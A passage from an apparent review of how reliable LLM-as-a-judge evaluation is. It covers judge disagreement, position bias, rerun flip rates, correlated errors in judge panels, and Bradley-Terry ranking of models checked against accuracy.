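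Choosing one judge at random gave a different winner from the full panel about half the time, and collecting more answers did not help. Two of the five judges preferred a different model from the panel's winner, and Qwen rated its own answers equal to the winner's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that judges take turns across the questions, which costs no more than using a single judge. This reduced the share of wrong winners from 51% to 20% with five gradings per question, and to 0.2% with 50. A winner counts as wrong if it differs from the one given by the panel's average, so this measure would miss any bias that all five judges share.

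### How the choice of models moves the ceiling

High reliability may only mean that the systems being compared differ widely in quality, so Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the scored answers next to any reliability figure. Anand's 42 systems range from 2024 models to the strongest current ones. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of the total variation in marks due to differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and to 1.9% on the screened prompts. On Arena-Hard, the share was still 15.7%.

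Neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points on average. With one judge, the chance of ranking two neighbours in the wrong order was 45% to 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The main results also look better because Anand ranks "systems" rather than models. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from the prompt settings. Ranking models instead lowers the nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. These lower figures are more relevant to leaderboard readers, who usually want to compare models.

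### Better instructions and reference answers

Anand also marked MT-Bench answers under the benchmark's own protocol, which has a different template, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for questions on maths, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both tests, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to three. (The 0.798 matches the figure for six current judges by coincidence, since that figure comes from the general marking scheme.)

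Reaching a reliability close to the ceiling can require a very large number of items. Under this protocol, one judge needs 77 items to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, and cannot reach 0.80. On the full data, before Anand matched the two tests, the ceiling was 0.804 and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 items. Neither result for 0.80 deserves much weight, because the two estimated ceilings differ by only 0.006.

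The template, scale and references all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. An earlier test by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the references did. They gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary instructions, in six when told to reason first, and in three when given a reference solution. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. The comparison of matching and judging on MATH also suggested that references help.

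### Choosing between two answers

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that scores for single answers would probably change more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changed. Anand tested this by comparing 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Four judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose the better one.

The judges disagreed much less about the systems than they had when giving marks. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, and one judge reached a reliability of 0.93 with 24 items. After Anand removed the oldest models, which were easy to tell apart, the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974. Only 11 systems had complete data for both orders. The 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.934 to 1.000, so even its lower end exceeds the ceiling for MT-Bench under either marking scheme.

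Despite the ceiling of 0.986, one judge can't reliably detect differences between systems smaller than about 9 percentage points, even with unlimited items. The published model-by-judge variance of 0.0011 implies this minimum (1.96 × √0.0022). The systems' win rates against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 10% to 87%, and a spread that wide makes almost any measurement look reliable.

Pairwise judges can also be easier to sway than judges that mark each answer separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test in which models added superficial features that the judge tended to favour. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but changed only 9% of verdicts based on separate marks.

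### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This shift varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one of them. It therefore does not cancel out in a ranking against a fixed opponent the way a uniform shift would.

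Other studies find large differences between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most repeatable judges, so running them again would not have revealed their position bias.

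The direction of the bias varies too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that on average they favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that some judges favoured the second answer when comparing summaries of news articles. Of the 908 comparisons in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model chose the second answer in both orders in 794, and the first answer in both orders in only one. An evaluator therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount.

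The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise called it a tie. They also suggested assigning positions at random, which takes fewer judgments and works well with many comparisons. In Anand's survey of published papers with judged comparisons, only about 16% reported controlling the order, although some of the others scored each answer separately, so order did not matter.

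### Published improvements and the noise floor

Anand compared the improvements that papers report with the minimum detectable differences. The survey provided 60 improvements on scales that Anand could convert to 0–5 and 53 differences in win rate.

The median improvement was 0.28 points on the 0–5 scale. With 30 items and one judge, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the screened prompts. Most of the papers used other benchmarks, whose noise Anand did not measure, so the fairest comparison is with the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference with all 80 MT-Bench questions. On MT-Bench's own scale, the median improvement was 0.3 points and the minimum detectable difference was almost 1.

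The 0.54 threshold comes from the general marking scheme and the nine-judge panel. Results for MT-Bench's own protocol imply a threshold of about 0.47 with 80 questions. The typical gain would still be far below that, although the largest of the 17 gains might not be.

The threshold may be too high for some of these papers for a more serious reason. It reflects how much judges disagree about very different models, whereas many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favors the original's style will often favor the modified version's style too, and this part of the error cancels. In an extreme case from Anand's data, where both sets of answers in each pair came from the same system under the same settings, the usual test reported a false difference for only 2.5% of pairs. A small gain over a closely related model could therefore be real even if it falls below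 the threshold for unrelated models. But few papers provide the information needed to check this, as only about a fifth report whether they ran the evaluation more than once.

The median difference in win rate was 7 points. With one judge and both orders, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805, and 37 of the 53 published differences fell below this threshold. Anand attributes this to the small number of items rather than the ceiling, but the study's own figures suggest otherwise, because the threshold would still be about 9 points with unlimited items. Adding a second judge lowered the threshold to between 7.1 and 7.5 points, and 27 of the 53 differences were still too small to detect.

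### Whether the same items separate other models

A good item should separate new models as well as it separates the models evaluators used to select it. Anand tested this by repeatedly splitting the models into random halves, ranking the items by discrimination in each half, and correlating the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.76 for the screened prompts, 0.60 for MT-Bench and 0.55 for Arena-Hard. The discrimination rankings of judged items can therefore be fairly stable, and screening seems to help.

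These correlations would probably be lower for new models. The same model could appear in both halves under different prompt settings, so the halves were not fully independent. The range for the screened prompts was also wide, from 0.41 to 0.89.

Anand screened the prompts by how widely the models' scores varied on each one, not by whether better models scored higher, so a prompt on which weak models beat strong ones could pass. The results show some sign of this problem. Model variance on the screened prompts was about ten times that on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044), but model-item variance was also higher (0.474 against 0.286), which means the order of the models often differed from prompt to prompt.

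Compared with MT-Bench, the screened prompts raised the share of variance due to systems by a factor of 3.2 for OpenAI's judges and 3.8 for Anthropic's. The screening therefore did not just reproduce the preferences of GPT-4.1, the judge that selected the prompts.

### Reliability and agreement with experts

Anand could compare the judges with people on one older task, *SummEval* (2020), a collection of machine-written news summaries rated by experts and crowd workers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes the ratings as running from 1 to 5 for each of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Anand used the ratings for one of these qualities, which three experts and five crowd workers gave to 16 summarisation systems on 100 articles.

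The judges were more consistent with one another than the people were. The variance from raters favouring particular systems was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for the judges, 0.34 times for the experts and 0.67 times for the crowd workers. These ratios imply single-rater ceilings of about 0.88 to 0.93 for a judge, 0.75 for an expert and 0.60 for a crowd worker. The ceiling therefore comes from using one rater, whether human or model. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) also found much closer agreement among the SummEval experts than among the crowd workers.

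More consistent judging only modestly improved agreement with the experts. Moving from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, and Kendall's tau with the experts' combined ranking rose from 0.596 to 0.710. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 systems, the number in the wrong order fell from about 24 to 17. The last few increases in items and judges did not improve tau. The judges' top three overlapped with the experts' top three by only 23% to 32%, compared with 19% by chance, and adding items and judges did not increase the overlap.

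Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the experts, because three are too few to produce a perfectly reliable ranking. But random errors by the experts would not explain why the judges agree so closely on a different ranking.

Errors that all the judges share do explain it. If every judge overrates the same model, the formula counts the excess as real model variance, which raises the calculated reliability. Answer length may be one source of shared error. On the public chat benchmarks, it accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between Anand's systems. Longer answers may sometimes score higher because they are better, and Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and pairwise verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, though, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time.

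Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors with a different panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to classify how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

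9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of 3.5 for ten judges choosing between pairs of chat answers. Adding judges still reduces the effect of each one's preferences, as Anand found, but can't remove the errors they share. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

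## Rerunning a judge and replacing it with another

A judge that grades the same answers twice will change a few of its verdicts, even at a temperature of zero. Over a benchmark of several hundred questions, these changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely affect the top of a ranking. Replacing the judge with another model can change the ranking much more. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because its members make many of the same mistakes.

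### Why identical answers get different verdicts

Evaluators who want repeatable verdicts usually fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero. This lowers the flip rate (how often a grader changes its verdict on an identical answer) but does not eliminate flips. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at a temperature of 1 to 2.8% at zero, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions.

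In principle, a model at temperature zero always picks the most probable next word, so the same input should always produce the same output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three possible reasons why it does not. They come from earlier research, and the study did not test them:

- **Rounding:** Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the fours first gives 1,010. Cloud services process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions.
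- **Routing:** Some models consist of many smaller networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The choice can depend on which other requests are in the same batch.
- **Hardware:** A provider may send two identical requests to different generations of chips.

Any of these could change the word probabilities very slightly. If two words are almost equally probable, a slight change is enough to make the judge pick the other one, and the rest of its reasoning may then lead to a different verdict.

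### Flip rates of four judges

Ayyagari stored one set of answers from ten models and had four judges grade them ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

Ten runs make 45 pairs of runs. If a judge prefers a model's answer in a of the ten runs and the GPT-4 answer in the others, the flip rate for that comparison is:

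flip rate = a × (10 − a) / 45

The flip rate for a comparison is 20% when a single run differs from the rest and 56% when the runs split evenly. The flip rates in the table are averages over all comparisons, including the many on which the judge never changed its verdict.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate on Arena-Hard comparisons where the verdict ever changed | Average mark, MT-Bench |
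|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.9% | 5.3% | 39.6% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 37.8% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 39.8% | 7.64 |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Its verdicts were close to evenly split on many of these, and only 26% of them had just one dissenting run. The judges differed greatly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently, but their verdicts on those comparisons were split to a similar degree.

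A judge's flip rate also depends on what it is comparing. In a pilot test on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku compared two Gemini models directly and had a flip rate of 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The two Gemini models may have been closer in quality than most of the ten models were to the old GPT-4, but the verdict format also differed. A flip rate measured against a weak opponent may therefore underestimate the rate in close contests.

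The figures could also be too low because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, which lets a provider return a stored verdict instead of running the judge again. If the provider cached some judges' verdicts more than others', this would also explain part of the difference between judges. All four judges ran on a single Google cloud platform, so the results might differ on another platform. Gemini had the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, which could have made its verdicts either more or less stable.

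### From flips to rankings

A flip rate of 5% has little effect on a model's total score. For verdicts that are either a win or a loss, the variance between reruns is half the flip rate. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, Gemini's reruns therefore give a win rate a standard error of:

√(0.0494 / 2 / 500) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Gemini's rankings had the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the GPT-4 answers overall to losing to them. Models with nearly equal scores sometimes swapped places. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. At Gemini's average flip rate, a gap that small should reverse in about 36% of runs, and it reversed in four out of ten.

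The other judges always put the same model first too, but their next few places were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three contained different models in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53% of pairs, and Haiku's in 36% to 56%.

Ayyagari attributes the changes in the Sonnet rankings to noisier judging, but the closeness of the models on either side of the cut-off probably matters more. The flip rates do not fit Ayyagari's explanation well, since Sonnet 4.5's rate on Arena-Hard was nearly the same as Gemini's and Sonnet 4.6's was lower. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but in three of its ten runs the models in fifth and sixth place were tied, so a single flip could decide which one made the top five.

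### The limit set by the number of prompts

To find out which differences in rank were meaningful, Ayyagari simulated 20,000 evaluations for each judge and benchmark. Each simulation drew prompts at random, with repeats, and used one of the judge's ten verdicts for each prompt. Two neighbouring models counted as distinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the simulations.

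Of the nine pairs of neighbours in each ranking, six or seven were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard and two to four on AlpacaEval 2. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. When Ayyagari removed the variation between reruns, only one of the seven results changed, from six indistinguishable pairs to five. Variation between reruns alone could make up to four pairs indistinguishable, but most of these were already indistinguishable because of the choice of prompts.

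The same limit would apply to a programmatic grader with the same number of prompts. The exact counts depend on the models, since a group with larger differences in quality would have fewer indistinguishable neighbours in the ranking.

Ayyagari recommends that leaderboards run each judge at least five times. This would show how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs but add little precision. For a win rate near 50% on Arena-Hard, variation between Gemini's reruns accounts for about a tenth of the total variance. Even an unlimited number of reruns would lower the standard error only from 2.2 points to 2.1. An evaluator able to run five times as many gradings would usually gain more from additional prompts or a second judge.

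### Replacing the judge

Rerunning a judge on Arena-Hard gave rankings with an average Kendall's tau between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the judge. Most changes of judge lowered tau further:

| Judges compared | Tau, Arena-Hard | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not available |
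| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not available |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not available |

With ten models, a tau of 0.42 means that the two judges disagree about the order of roughly 13 of the 45 pairs. This estimate is imprecise, and two unrelated rankings could produce a tau that high by chance. Still, this kind of disagreement creates the single-judge ceiling in Anand's study.

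Ayyagari limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. This could exaggerate the disagreement between judges, because one judge may penalise an unfinished answer more than another. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where every available tau was at least 0.87. However, Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest agreement with Gemini on Arena-Hard, did not complete AlpacaEval 2, so that comparison is missing.

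Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that seemed likely in advance, for example because a company presents one model as better than another. Twelve of them held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that graded them. Among the seven that failed:

- In three cases, the judges disagreed about the better model.
- In two cases, every judge usually preferred the expected model, but one judge reversed the order in some runs.
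- In two cases, every judge preferred the other model.

This test is strict, and adding more judges can only lower the number of orderings that pass. If each judge only has to prefer the expected model in most of its runs, ten of the 15 orderings hold. In the last two cases, the expectation may have been wrong. For instance, all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, even after adjustments for answer length.

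Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have favoured its own answers, or the unfinished answers may explain the disagreement.

Marks on a scale are even less comparable across judges than rankings are. For the same MT-Bench answers, Gemini gave an average of 9.58 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. A model graded by Gemini could therefore appear almost two points better than an equally good one graded by Sonnet.

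### Upgrading a judge

Evaluators can't always keep using the same judge. Ayyagari had planned to include an older Gemini Pro model, but the platform withdrew it during the study. A programmatic grader, or a judge with downloadable weights, stays available as long as someone keeps a copy. Replacing a scoring rule can also reorder a leaderboard, as Hugging Face's regrading showed, but the leaderboard's operators can choose when to make the change.

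A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four Qwen3 judges of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They compared each judge with the next one up on three sets of answer pairs with human labels, making 18 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a significant improvement, both between the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) and the next (4 billion). On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference.

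Swapping one MiniMax release for another could change a leaderboard even though accuracy did not change significantly, because the two releases' errors may favour different models. Yang and colleagues did not rank models with the old and new judges, which would have tested this directly.

Which judge is most accurate also depends on the test. In the same study, GLM-5.1 was best on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM (a set of general instructions) and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by Cohen's kappa with the reference labels on three test sets, and the ranking also changed between sets. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench.

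Kendall's tau between the judges' published ranks on MT-Bench and JudgeBench is only 0.36. It is 0.72 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of pairs with one accepted and one rejected answer. Some of the disagreement with MT-Bench is probably noise, because the kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference could move a judge several places. The kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. An evaluator who chooses a judge by its MT-Bench agreement would therefore learn little about how well it can recognise a correct solution.

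Most judges were also less consistent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. When Norman and colleagues reran 17 of the judges three to five times, 14 gave less consistent verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although the average drop was small, from 0.944 to 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, altering 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The two strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent on the harder questions by both measures.

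Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself on JudgeBench, at 0.979, but its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Even a small edit to the instructions can change how a judge marks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured this with the graded response model, an extension of item response theory to marks on a scale. The model gives the probability that an answer of quality θ gets a mark of at least k under wording p of the instructions:

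P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(p) × (θ − β(p, k))))

The threshold β(p, k) is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of getting mark k or higher. The slope α(p) is how steeply that chance rises with quality, as in the item response model described earlier. Suppose the slope is 2 and the threshold for a mark of 4 is 0.5. An answer of quality θ = 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the instructions raised the threshold to 0.9, the chance would fall to 55%.

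Choi and colleagues fitted this model to seven judges. Each judge marked the same answers under the original instructions and under three versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated two statistics. The first is how much the spread of θ among answers with the same mark varies between wordings, relative to its average, and they considered up to 0.10 acceptable. The second is called marginal reliability:

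marginal reliability = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty of each estimate)

The study required a marginal reliability of at least 0.70 and low variation between wordings. No judge met both standards on every criterion it marked. When marking news summaries, GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency, but its variation between wordings was too high for coherence, at 0.29. GPT-4o-mini's variation was 0.06 for coherence but 0.92 for consistency. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability.

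These statistics cannot show whether a judge is right, because θ comes from the judge's own marks. A judge that always gave longer answers higher marks would have a high marginal reliability. For generated images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' marks had almost no correlation with human ratings. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. The method also applies only to marks on a scale, not to pairwise verdicts.

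### Panels with shared errors

A panel can't remove errors that its members share, so asking one judge several times helps least. Yang and colleagues took majority votes from repeated runs of the same judge at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, errors in different runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

With the smallest Qwen3 judge, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is weak evidence that correlated errors make extra votes less useful, because a majority of five independent judges that are each right 46.3% of the time would be right only 43% of the time. The results for all the panels are stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors differed from the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while predictions that allowed for correlation differed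 by only 0.8 and 0.4 points.

Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would. The first five judges in Kohli's panel provided about 2.0 effective votes, and all nine provided 2.2. As a panel like this grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1 divided by the average error correlation, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6. Weighting the judges unequally recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

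On two of Kohli's tasks, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one and 91.2% to 88.7% on the other. But finding the best judge requires trusted labels. Without them, an evaluator could just as easily pick a poor judge, and a panel offers some protection against that.

More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average accuracy of 92% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Although these judges come from three different companies, their errors were more correlated than those of three Gemini models, which had a correlation of 0.42 on the same pairs. Some of the correlation could come from wrong labels in the test set, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label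 and appear to share an error.

The number of effective votes measures how independent a panel's errors are, and adding judges that are wrong more often can raise it. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the number from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

Evaluators can also overstate the evidence by treating every vote as independent. If ten judges each compare two systems on the same 100 prompts, they cast 1,000 votes. In simulated evaluations of this size on one category of RewardBench, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that treated each prompt as one observation found one 52% of the time. In 28% of the evaluations, only the first test found a significant difference. In mathematics, this happened at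 most 2% of the time.

Averaging the judges' votes on each prompt before calculating the uncertainty corrects the confidence interval but does not remove any bias that all ten judges share.

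## Pairwise comparison of answers, by judges and by the public

Anand's judges agreed closely when they chose between two answers, but judges can agree on a ranking that has little to do with correctness. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) checked pairwise rankings against known answers. On four of five benchmarks, a modest judge model without an answer key ranked models in almost the same order as their accuracy did. This is the strongest evidence so far that judging can recover a rule-based ranking, although it provides little evidence about models of nearly equal ability. Public voting sites also rank models by pairwise comparison, and their leading models are often so close that a few votes or an adjustment for writing style can change the order.

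### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise verdicts say only which of two answers won. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns them into one score θ for each model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. The formula also means that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 and 3, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5, or 82% of the time, even if the two are never compared directly.

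Now suppose that A and C are also compared, and A wins only 75 of 100 comparisons. No three scores fit all the results exactly, so the method uses the scores that make the results most probable, which are 1.25 for A, 0.96 for B and 0 for C. Only the differences between scores matter, so one score can be set to 0.

| Comparison | Observed wins for the first model | Fitted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 57 |
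| B against C | 75 | 72 |
| A against C | 75 | 78 |

The fit changes the win counts between individual pairs of models but keeps each model's total wins (135 for A, 115 for B and 50 for C). Voting sites usually rescale the scores so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. On that scale, A leads B by about 51 points, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

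One score per model does not always predict how two models compare head to head. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the chain rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that it understates the gap between closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a developer comparing a new version of a model with an old one, who should look at the votes between the two as well as their scores.

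### Five benchmarks without their answer keys

Remeli and Hardt removed the options from the multiple-choice questions in Chandak and colleagues' filtered versions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Without seeing the answer key, a judge compared two models' answers to the same question and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For comparison, the same judge also marked answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, again without the key.

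| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparisons (rounded) | Kendall's tau with accuracy, pairwise | Kendall's tau with accuracy, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

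The pairwise ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on the first four benchmarks, but about a fifth on SimpleQA. The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) above 0.9, but the correlation cannot have been that high on SimpleQA, where tau was 0.56 among 11 models.

The judge's lack of knowledge probably explains the poor result, since gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself. OpenAI's o3, which answered 59.3% correctly, reached a tau of 0.82 as a judge. Two other judges that knew few of the answers, Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 27B, reached only 0.16 and 0.24.

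Whether pairwise judging gave a better ranking depended on the judge. With gpt-oss-20b, marking answers one at a time gave a slightly better ranking on every benchmark except SimpleQA. With o3, marking single answers was also slightly better on average (a tau of 0.85, against 0.82 for pairs). Pairwise judging had its largest advantage with phi-4, whose average tau was 0.60 for pairs and 0.03 for single answers. On SimpleQA, phi-4 marked 77% of the responses that declined to answer as incorrect, which penalised cautious models.

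Gemma was the exception among the weak judges on SimpleQA. It accepted 91% of the attempted answers, but its rejections fell mostly on the least accurate models, so its single marks gave a tau of 0.67. An evaluator without the answer key could not have known in advance that the rejections would follow this pattern.

The accuracy ranking is an imperfect standard too. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, it came from multiple-choice answers, while the judges compared free-form ones. Some models may rank differently in the two formats, which would lower tau even with a perfect judge. For GSM8K and SimpleQA, a larger model checked the answers against the key.

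### How weak verdicts add up

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer with probability c when only one of two answers is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' accuracies. The share of questions that only A gets right, minus the share that only B gets right, is always p_A − p_B. The expected win rate is therefore:

P(A wins) = ½ + (c − ½) × (p_A − p_B)

Even a judge that is right only 70% of the time gives the more accurate model a small advantage. If A's accuracy is 10 points higher than B's, A should win 52% of the comparisons. About 2,400 independent comparisons would be enough to distinguish that from a tie. The Bradley-Terry model also combines evidence from many opponents, and each model on MMLU-Pro took part in roughly 5,000 comparisons. (These are not independent, because they reuse the same 492 answers from each model.)

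The argument fails if the judge has a preference when both answers are right or both are wrong. Let t be the share of such pairs and b the judge's extra chance of choosing A on them:

P(A wins) = ½ + (c − ½) × (p_A − p_B) + b × t

In Remeli and Hardt's data, t was about 58%. If the judge in the example chose B's style on 55% of the pairs counted in t, b would be −0.05 and A's expected win rate would fall from 52% to 49.1%. B would then rank above A despite being less accurate, and more comparisons would not correct the order, as with the model-dependent grading errors discussed earlier.

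### Length, style and self-preference

Remeli and Hardt tested for such preferences by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in answer length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Another term recorded whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. These corrections slightly improved the match with accuracy on some benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, but otherwise changed little.

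The judges' preferences mostly favoured the more accurate models. The average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68 when the analysis was limited to pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Correctness could not have decided these pairs, so the judges must have liked something else about the better models' answers.

One such cue was echo, Remeli and Hardt's term for a model repeating itself after its final answer instead of stopping. They took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo and added repetitions to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, chose the first answer 65% of the time before the repetitions were added, 29% when the first answer had them, and 81% when the second did. On the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

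Echo made the ranking more accurate because weak models echoed most. The echo rate on BBH ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. If all the models were strong and stopped cleanly, this cue would disappear, and the pairwise ranking could become less accurate.

### Models close in ability

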